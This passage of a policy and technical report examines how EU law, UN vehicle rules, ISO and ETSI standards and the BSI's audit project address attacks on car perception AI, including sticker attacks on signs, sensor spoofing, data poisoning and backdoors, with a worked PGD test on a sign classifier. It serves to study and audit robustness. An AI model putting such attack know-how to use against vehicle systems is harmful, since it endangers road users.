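A 2026 delegated act from the European Commission adds automated valet parking, among other things, to the approval requirements under Regulation 2018/858. An EU implementing regulation from the same year adds a technical annex on this parking function to the rules for fully automated vehicles. Both acts extend approval to new functions rather than turning Article 15 into requirements for perception.

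The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postpones the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These dates matter little for cars, because Articles 107 and 109 set no deadline for the Commission to act.

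A version of the Omnibus on artificialintelligenceact.eu would also let the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where a product law in Section A of Annex I gives equivalent protection. The Commission would have to adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027. The car regulations are in Section B, so this power would not cover them.

### The UN rules for automated driving systems

UNECE's vehicle forum approved two parallel sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Neither set has direct legal force yet.

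Global Technical Regulation 26 is the version for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each participating country must start a process to bring all or part of the text into its national law. A country that decides it can't do so must tell the forum why.

UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent them the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

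The rules do not cover assisted driving, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports. They would therefore not have applied to Tesla's Autopilot in the phantom tests or to C2, the car that missed stop signs with stickers on them.

For the systems it does cover, the manufacturer must have a safety management system, monitor the vehicles in service, and submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, backed by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real traffic. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report reproduced by the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

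The draft's general requirement is that the system drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The system must also obey traffic rules and not cause collisions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, supported adopting the draft but objected that nobody has defined how to measure such a driver. It also considered an absolute ban on causing collisions unachievable, because dirt can cover a sensor and other road users can act unpredictably.

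This dispute affects how a car that misses the stop sign with stickers would be judged. One manufacturer could compare its fleet's crash rate with that of careful human drivers. If the fleet has half as many crashes per kilometre, one missed stop sign hardly changes the result. Another could compare how the car and a careful driver respond to the same altered sign. The driver would read the sign and stop, so a car that drives on would fail. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers use different approaches without presuming that any is better.

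The second comparison is much more useful against attackers, because past crash rates reflect few attacks or none. An authority could ask for it under the new rules. A manufacturer might reply that it only has to prevent harm that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, which is how AUTOCRYPT summarises the safety objective. Sticker attacks have been in the research literature since 2017, so they would be hard to call unforeseeable. Whether they are preventable depends on the car's defences, such as a map of known signs.

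AUTOCRYPT describes the rules' cybersecurity requirements as consistent with Regulations 155 and 156. The drafters are still working out what manufacturers must report. An earlier text listed cases in which a safety-relevant electronic control unit had been compromised. A proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would change this to any cybersecurity threat identified to such a unit. A sticker on a road sign doesn't compromise a control unit, so the earlier text would not cover it. The proposed wording could cover it only if the authority accepts that an altered sign is a threat to the unit that reads it.

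The rules are meant to be technology-neutral, so their central requirements are the same for neural networks and conventional code. UNECE's experts have discussed AI separately, and their 2023 draft guidance, also on GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment and renew the certification if an update significantly changes a certified function. Retraining a detector to resist adversarial stickers might count as such a change if the detector recognises signs differently afterwards. The experts' January 2025 agenda, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*, included the BSI's guidelines for testing AI security in cars, which the next section covers.

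More specific requirements could come in the second phase of the UN work. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group has asked for a mandate to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts expected by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029.

### General standards for AI security

Several standards bodies have written AI standards that apply to any industry, and most of these govern how a company works. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, and companies can be certified to it. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risks. Neither includes a test of the model, so a carmaker could follow both and still sell a detector that misses signs with stickers on them. ISO/IEC 27090 addresses attacks on AI systems more directly, but it offers guidance rather than requirements and was still a draft in 2025.

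ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) comes closest to providing a test. It describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The certificates in the section on defences are examples of such methods. Users of the standard still decide which changes to the input to consider and what result is good enough.

In early 2026, the European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to end of life. Developers must design a system to withstand adversarial attacks and test its security before release. They can choose which attacks to test, and the standard sets no maximum success rate for those attacks. It is voluntary for carmakers unless a law or a customer's contract refers to it.

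CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, are preparing standards to support the AI Act, including one on cybersecurity (prEN 18282). It was still a draft at the end of 2025, and delays in preparing the standards were one reason the Omnibus set later dates. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard, developers who follow it are normally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement in the Act. Carmakers would not benefit automatically because Article 15 doesn't bind them directly, but the Commission could use the same standard when it writes vehicle rules.

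Wallace Ruiz, in *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, proposes a requirement that has the form of a test. He works for the testing company DEKRA and wants to extend SESIP, a scheme for certifying the security of connected devices, to AI components. The requirement is that a given type of attack, within a given limit, must not raise the model's error above a given value. All three are blanks for somebody to fill in. The demands on the attack rise with the certification level:

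| SESIP level | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | Random changes or publicly available attack tools |
| 3 | State-of-the-art attacks designed for the application |
| 4 and 5 | Formal or semi-formal arguments for robustness |

Results from earlier sections show how much a test's outcome depends on the blanks. Suppose the rule allowed an average error of 5 metres in the distance to a car less than 20 metres ahead. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, openpilot's error was 0.3 metres under random noise and 34 metres under the self-tuning PGD. It would pass a level 2 test that used only random changes and fail one that used this attack. Public tools can run PGD, so the choice between the two options at level 2 could decide whether openpilot passes.

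Whether a system passes also depends on where it is tested. If a patch may succeed in at most 10 per cent of images, AdROD's continuous mode would pass on the private road, where the rate was 2.5 per cent, but fail in the third-party challenge, where the rates were 22 and 31 per cent. At levels 4 and 5, existing proofs would be of little use to a manufacturer because they cover few objects with a patch on them.

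Wallace Ruiz acknowledges that the scheme still has no catalogue of methods for attacking AI and no rules for retraining or adversarial testing. Without a common catalogue, two laboratories could reach opposite conclusions about the same detector.

### Which rules name which attacks

Regulations 155 and 185 both call for tests, but neither prescribes a particular attack on perception. The table compares Annex 5 of Regulation 155, which binds carmakers now, with Article 15 of the AI Act, which applies to them only through future vehicle rules. The last two columns are based on all the standards and laws in this section.

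| Attack class | Named in Regulation 155, Annex 5 | Named in AI Act, Article 15 | Prescribed test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered signs, stickers and road patches | Only by analogy with a manipulated sensor reading | Yes, as adversarial examples | None | None |
| Projections, lasers and sound aimed at the camera | Interference with sensors, in general terms | Yes, if designed to make the model fail | None | None |
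| False LiDAR and radar signals | Interference with sensors, in general terms | Yes, if designed to make the model fail | None | None |
| Poisoned data and backdoors | Only by analogy with software built to enable an attack | Yes, as data poisoning and model poisoning | None | None |
| Copied models | Yes, as extraction of proprietary software | Yes, as attacks on confidentiality | None | None |
| Written commands to language-based models | No | Not by name, but they fit the definition of adversarial examples | None | None |

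## The BSI's requirements and audit tests for AI in vehicles

Vehicle rules let manufacturers decide which attacks on perception to test, and few people have published a worked example of such a test. The BSI, Germany's cybersecurity authority, has published one. With ZF and TÜViT, it wrote 50 requirements for AI in vehicles and tried three of them on a network that classifies traffic signs.

### Advice without the power to approve

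The BSI does research, develops test criteria and advises the government, companies and consumers, but it doesn't approve vehicles. In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) does that, and the BSI exchanges information about AI in cars with the KBA and other authorities. The BSI's Technical Guidelines are recommendations that become binding only when a law, an authority or a contract requires compliance.

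A carmaker can ignore the BSI's requirements for AI without breaking any rule. The requirements could still matter in practice, because an authority applying UN Regulation 155 has to judge whether a manufacturer's security tests were adequate, and the regulation sets no criteria for neural networks.

The BSI might also have gained a formal role under the EU's AI Act. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (December 2024) considered oversight by the BSI technically reasonable but said the decision was political and still open. The decision matters less for cars than for other products, because the Act applies to carmakers only through vehicle law.

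### From dirty signs to deliberate attacks

The BSI set up a centre for AI in 2019 to coordinate test criteria, because auditors could not simply apply the standards for conventional IT to neural networks. Its early work on cars mostly concerned ordinary disturbances. According to the BSI's project overview, *Artificial Intelligence*, sign recognition must work in bad weather and with a damaged camera or a dirty sign. In 2020, the BSI published a case study on how well testers can assess sign recognition under different conditions. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) names the university ETH Zürich and the company LatticeFlow as the BSI's partners in the study. Von Twickel heads the BSI division for transport systems and co-wrote the later audit paper.

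In 2022, the BSI, the German association of testing companies and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute presented the Certification Readiness Matrix, a table for assessing how well auditors can examine a given use of AI. One side of the table lists the phases of the system's life cycle and its place in the larger product, and the other lists technical aspects. Comparing several tables shows where one use of AI is harder to audit than another, or whether auditing tools have improved over time. A year later, von Twickel still described the methods and tools for auditing AI as missing or "not yet sufficiently applicable in practice".

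AIMobilityAuditPrep, the BSI's project with ZF and TÜViT, was meant to change that for cars. At its launch, Silke Bargstädt-Franke, then head of the responsible BSI department, said that nobody could develop testing standards on paper and that the BSI needed partners with practical experience (eeNews Europe, *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*). Both partners had a commercial interest in future rules, since ZF sells driving systems and TÜViT sells tests.

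The project took twelve months and, according to B2B Cyber Security, produced the 50 requirements, an expandable test environment and a demonstration in simulation that the tests are feasible. The BSI released the final documents on 15 December 2022. In *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), the BSI says it limited the work to certain aspects of cars because the subject is so complex.

### How the 50 requirements came about

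The project team took the points that matter for AI from existing safety and security standards and reworded those that assumed conventional code. Where the standards had nothing suitable, the team wrote new requirements. The requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation over the whole life of a system. Alagarswamy and colleagues, who describe the method, left out fairness and privacy.

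Under Requirement 7, performance must stay within "the allowed worst-case error". The requirement is based on several test methods that von Twickel lists from the safety standard ISO 26262, including deliberately injecting faults, guessing likely errors, and stressing the system. In the AI version, the worst case can be bad weather or an adversarial attack.

Requirement 33 needed more rewording. ISO 26262 recommends a back-to-back test, in which engineers give the same inputs to a design model and the finished code and compare the outputs. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so there is no separate design that would produce the right answer for every picture. The requirement therefore calls for an explanation of the network's decisions, which a tester can compare with what the designers intended.

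Each requirement has a grade for each level from ASIL A to ASIL D. Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and a small "o" means "not recommended", according to Alagarswamy and colleagues. In ISO 26262 itself, the "o" means there is no recommendation for or against a method. A manufacturer works out the ASIL of the function, then selects requirements based on their grade for that level.

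Alagarswamy and colleagues also sorted the requirements by how a tester checks them. In a metric-based test, the tester compares a measurement with a threshold. In an evidence-based test, the tester examines documents, code or data. The three requirements they discuss in detail are all "highly recommended" at every ASIL.

| Requirement | Applies to | How to test it | Work needed to specify it for a new use |
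|---|---|---|---|
| 7: Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Entire system | Measurement | Major |
| 30: Training, test and evaluation data are independent | AI subsystem | Evidence | Minor |
| 33: Somebody explains the model's decisions, so that testers can compare the model with its intended design | AI subsystem | Measurement and evidence | Minor |

The last column is important for requirement 7, which doesn't specify an attack, a limit on the attacker or an acceptable error, so testers have to supply all three. Wallace Ruiz's proposal for certifying AI components leaves the same three things unspecified.

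### Why they audited a sign display

Alagarswamy and colleagues compared ten possible uses of AI in a car and looked for one that they could audit with limited means. They dropped route planning, driver monitoring and the prediction of other road users' behaviour because they considered direct attacks on the AI in these functions unrealistic. Collision avoidance, lane changing, adaptive cruise control and map-based localisation fell out because they typically need larger models and have fewer suitable datasets. Three uses remained:

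| Use | Relevance to safety | Complexity of the audit | Ease of attack | Resources needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | High | Medium | Simple | Medium |
| Road user detection | High | Complex | Medium | Medium |
| Traffic sign assistant | Low | Simple | Simple | Low |

The audit tested the traffic sign assistant, which shows the driver the current signs but doesn't control the car, because this allowed more requirements to be tried with the same resources. That was a sensible way to try out a method, but the audit shows little about functions whose failure could kill people. The BSI's supplementary results (2022) prepare practical tests on two uses, but the published audit covers only one.

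The system under test was also simpler than a real assistant. The project left out the detector and audited only the classifier, a widely used network called ResNet-18. The team trained it on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection with 43 types of sign. They didn't augment the training set with altered copies of the pictures, such as darker or blurred ones.

### Two failures and two passes

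A display that leaves all decisions to the driver might not need an ASIL, but Alagarswamy and colleagues assumed ASIL A because another system could use the recognised signs to adjust the car's speed. They then audited each requirement by setting and justifying any open parameters, describing the test procedure, and giving a verdict of "pass" or "fail".

For requirement 7, they chose accuracy as the measure, heavy rain as the worst case and more than 90 per cent as the threshold. Software added the rain to ordinary pictures. They then repeated the test with PGD instead of rain. The table combines their results with the exact counts from von Twickel's slides. The slides number requirements 30 and 33 as 14 and 32 when reporting the verdicts.

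| Requirement | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Simulated heavy rain on 2,580 pictures | 2,031 correct (78.7%) | Fail |
| 7 | PGD with a budget of 0.3 on 2,580 pictures | 552 correct (21.4%) | Fail |
| 30 | Review of code, documentation and data | Three separate datasets | Pass |
| 33 | Heat maps for 60 pictures of each type of sign | Network relies on the centre of the picture | Pass |

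The rain result is too far below the threshold to be due to chance, since the margin of error with 2,580 pictures is about 1.6 percentage points. Von Twickel reports that the network was over 99 per cent accurate on ordinary pictures, which would mean fewer than 26 errors in 2,580, compared with 549 in the rain. A large drop was to be expected, though, because the team had trained the network without any altered pictures. The audit showed that the test can expose a weakness, but it did not show whether sign assistants on sale have it.

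Alagarswamy and colleagues state that the 90 per cent threshold is only an example. In a real audit, experts on the function would have to justify the threshold and check whether the simulated drops resemble real rain in strength and structure.

### Ninety per cent of what?

The choice of measure matters as much as the number. An average over all the pictures can hide a complete failure on some signs. The 2,580 pictures are exactly 60 for each of the 43 types, so the team probably used the same number of each. If so, a network that misread every picture of four types and got everything else right would score

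(2,580 − 240) / 2,580 ≈ 90.7%,

and pass. The four types could include "stop" and "give way". A separate threshold for each type would prevent this, but it would need more pictures. With only 60, a measured accuracy of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points.

Requirement 7 also applies to the entire system, while the test measured one network on single pictures. A real assistant sees each sign several times. Suppose it accepts a label once at least three of five pictures agree on it. If the errors are independent, the three-out-of-five calculation from the earlier stop-sign example raises the rain result from 78.7 to about 93 per cent, so the network would pass the threshold it failed on single pictures. The PGD result falls from 21.4 to about 7 per cent, because combining pictures makes a system that is usually wrong less accurate. Real errors come in runs, so the benefit would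 be smaller, but this rough calculation shows that the assistant's result can be better or worse than the classifier's.

### A budget of 0.3, but in which norm?

Alagarswamy and colleagues state a perturbation budget of 0.3 for the PGD attack but don't give the norm, the number of steps or the scale of the pixel values. Developers often rescale pixel values before feeding them to a network, commonly by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. The same budget can describe very different attacks depending on the norm, steps and scale. The last row of the table assumes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

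| Meaning of "0.3" | Change to each colour value, out of 255 steps |
|---|---|
| L∞, pixel values from 0 to 1 | Up to 76 |
| L∞, after division by a standard deviation of 0.25 | Up to 19 |
| L2, pixel values from 0 to 1, spread evenly over the image | About 1.4 |

On the first reading, the attacker may change each pixel value almost ten times as much as under the common budget of 8/255, and anyone would see the result. The total change could reach 16.6 in L2 norm, about 26 times the certified radius of 0.64 in the earlier randomised smoothing example. Hardly any known defence would keep 90 per cent accuracy under those conditions. But it would then be unclear why the network still classified 21 per cent of the pictures correctly. Guessing among 43 types gives about 2 per cent, and a thorough attack on an undefended network should reduce accuracy to that level or lower. The attack may have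 used too few steps.

On the last reading, the change would be almost invisible and the network extremely fragile. The network fails the requirement either way, but a carmaker would conclude from the first reading that the test may be unreasonably hard, and from the last that the network needs urgent work. Two laboratories that tested "PGD with a budget of 0.3" could also reach different verdicts on the same network. A usable specification would have to fix the norm, the pixel scale, the number of steps and the number of restarts from different starting points.

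The attack was also purely digital, because PGD changed the picture after the camera had recorded it. It could change every pixel, including the background. A network that passed this test could still misread a stop sign with a few stickers on it. Alagarswamy and colleagues acknowledge that physical attacks are the greater threat and that testing against them is more important.

### What the two passes leave out

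Requirement 30 is meant to prevent the common machine-learning mistake of testing a network on pictures almost identical to those it was trained on, which makes the network look more accurate than it is. The evidence of compliance was that the code split the data into three separate sets before training.

Sets can be separate, with no picture in more than one, without being independent. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn that pictures from one video recording of a scene must not end up in different sets. GTSRB carries this risk because its training pictures come in series of about 30 that show the same sign as a car approaches it. If a developer put a randomly chosen fifth of those pictures in the test set, almost every test picture would have a near-copy in the training set. Alagarswamy and colleagues report that their sets were both separate and independent, but not how they checked. An auditor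 could find out by asking whether each series stayed in one set.

Independent data sets also do not protect against poisoning, because a poisoned network can score well on a clean test set, as in the *BadNets* experiment.

For requirement 33, the team first stated what the network should base its decision on: the figure on the sign, its colour, its shape, or a combination of these. They then used Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heat map of the image regions that influenced a decision. It takes the outputs of a late layer in the network, which are a stack of coarse maps Aₖ, and calculates how strongly the score for the chosen sign depends on each map on average. With aₖ for that average, the heat map is

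H = max(0, Σ aₖAₖ).

Red areas in the heat maps mark the regions that raised the score most. The team looked at 60 heat maps for each of the 43 types and found the red areas in the centre of the picture.

This is weak evidence. A GTSRB picture is a close crop of one sign, so the sign fills most of the centre. At the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, a ResNet-18's final maps have only 7 by 7 cells, each corresponding to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A map that coarse can show that a network relies on the trees behind the sign, but not whether it relies on the digits or on a sticky note beside them. A network with a backdoor would probably pass too, because the auditor's pictures don't contain the trigger.

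The BSI has since become more sceptical of such methods. In 2025 it published a white paper about explanations that software, such as Grad-CAM, calculates after a decision. In its overview of AI projects, it now calls the secure and reliable use of these explanations in assessments questionable. The problem is greater when the audited company has an interest in the outcome, since it may be able to choose the method and the pictures that give the most reassuring maps. Alagarswamy and colleagues suggest that auditors could automatically check how much a decision depends on the background, which would at least give them a number instead of a person's impression of thousands of maps.

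### A safety grade for a security test

Using ASIL to select requirements is practical because carmakers already assign these levels. For requirements about unintended failures, it makes sense to demand more of functions that can cause more harm.

The ASIL works less well for attacks because none of the three ratings behind it measures the attacker's effort. A pattern that anyone can download and print has the same ASIL as one that requires extracting the model from the car first, as long as both make the car miss the same sign.

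The ASIL grades also made no difference in the published examples. Requirements 7, 30 and 33 are "highly recommended" at every level from ASIL A to ASIL D, so their wording is the same for a sign display as for a robotaxi that drives itself through junctions. They could differ only in their parameters, such as a higher threshold or a stronger attack, and ASIL has no rule for setting those.

The cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 has its own scale, the cybersecurity assurance level, which classifies how much security work a component needs. Von Twickel's slides mention it, but the published requirements use ASIL. The two could be combined, with ASIL determining how many errors are acceptable and a security rating determining how strong the test attack must be. A sign display would then need less accuracy than a robotaxi, but both would have to withstand any pattern freely available online.

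### The follow-up project and the papers for Geneva

The audit paper appeared in February 2023, and its public record shows no later revision. Changes were left to a second project, AIMobilityAudit, which was under way by June 2023. Its aims, according to von Twickel, were more complex example systems, further requirements, industrial-quality systems, tests of current defences, and a technical guideline for vehicle approval. These aims address most of the weaknesses that Alagarswamy and colleagues had named. They had also called for tests with real hardware at test facilities, because only these can show whether the requirements work in practice.

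In January 2025 the BSI submitted two papers with almost the same title to GRVA, the UNECE working party that prepares rules for automated and connected vehicles. One is *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (BSI, 2025), with the words "in Automotive" added to the title. GRVA lists the other (BSI, 2025) with "BSI Technical Guideline" in front of that title.

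Other evidence suggests that the two papers were contributions for discussion, although those words read like a description of a finished guideline. Both papers are dated 20 January 2025, the first day of the meeting and after the 23 October 2024 deadline for official documents. The agenda on GlobalAutoRegs lists them under an item on AI in vehicles for which GRVA planned only to hear about earlier discussions and continue "exchanging views". The field for the document's status is empty. Neither title contains a BSI Technical Guideline number, such as TR-03185-2. Nothing in this record shows that the BSI had issued a final guideline or that GRVA had adopted one.

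According to their title, the guidelines cover deriving security requirements for AI and evaluating them in practice. *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, a blog post by the security consultancy ADVISORI, describes the project's result as a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria so that companies identify risks early. It adds that large gaps remain in verifiable requirements.

A process is more flexible than a fixed test because it works for a lane detector as well as a sign classifier and doesn't become outdated when a new attack appears. Its weakness is that two manufacturers can follow it correctly and still choose different attacks and thresholds. In the audit of the sign classifier, for example, rain and PGD were both valid ways to specify requirement 7, so a manufacturer whose network passed the rain test could have stopped without testing PGD.

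The BSI's papers on validating the security of AI in vehicles were well timed, because UNECE's vehicle forum had adopted its general considerations on such AI in June 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs. However, the papers did not lead to a common test in the UN rules of June 2026.

### What the BSI's road-traffic report counted

For its September 2025 report on cybersecurity in road traffic, the BSI evaluated 107 reports of vulnerabilities and incidents from February 2024 to March 2025. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), exploiting most of the weaknesses required physical access to the car or at least proximity, for instance to connect over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. In 18 cases, an attacker could use the internet.

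The BSI names manipulated inputs to AI components and sensors as a new risk, but the cases described in heise online's *BSI* (2025) all involve conventional security flaws. In one, researchers combined twelve weaknesses in a Czech manufacturer's infotainment systems to install malware over Bluetooth. The weaknesses affected an estimated 1.4 million cars. In another, a configuration error exposed location data from about 800,000 Volkswagen electric vehicles on the internet.

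Of the 59 reports whose background the BSI could classify, 46 came from security analyses or research. The BSI considers criminal exploitation rather rare so far. This fits the EU risk assessment, but the BSI's figures, like that assessment, leave out attacks that people mistook for ordinary errors and never reported.

### QUAIDAL, A5 and other guides for every industry

Two newer BSI documents could help a carmaker with AI but were not written for vehicles. QUAIDAL, from 2025, is a guide to the quality of training data. It is closely related to requirement 30 and to poisoning, since a developer who checks the sources and labels of training images is more likely to find tampered ones. It doesn't test the finished model, so it can't show whether a detector withstands stickers. It also helps little when a carmaker buys a complete perception system without the training data.

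The other document is A5 (AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture), which the BSI released as a draft in July 2026 for comment until 31 August. The first criteria form a basic module that is independent of technology and application, according to usd's *A5* (2026), a news item from a security consultancy that planned to take part in the consultation. The audit method follows C5, the BSI's criteria for cloud services, and ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance reports. Under ISAE 3000, an independent auditor collects evidence and gives an opinion on whether an organisation meets stated criteria.

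This approach suits questions such as whether a company has assessed its AI risks or documented its tests. An auditor would need more specific criteria to find out whether a car recognises a stop sign with stickers on it. The BSI has written such criteria for other fields. Its catalogue for the financial sector, which usd describes as a practical testing framework for banks, combines questions about procedures with technical tests of robustness, data quality and security. An older catalogue, AIC4, covers cloud-based AI services.

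| BSI document | Written for vehicles | Status | Includes a worked attack on perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 requirements from AIMobilityAuditPrep (2022) | Yes | Project result, not binding | Yes, PGD on a sign classifier |
| Process guidelines for GRVA (2025) | Yes | Submitted for discussion, not binding | Not apparent from the public record |
| QUAIDAL (2025) | No | Guidance, not binding | No |
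| A5 (2026) | No | Draft for consultation | No, the basic module is independent of the application |

A carmaker could use A5 to organise its audits, QUAIDAL to check its data and the 50 requirements to plan tests of its perception software. It would still have to choose the attacks and thresholds itself, and persuade the approval authority that it had chosen well.
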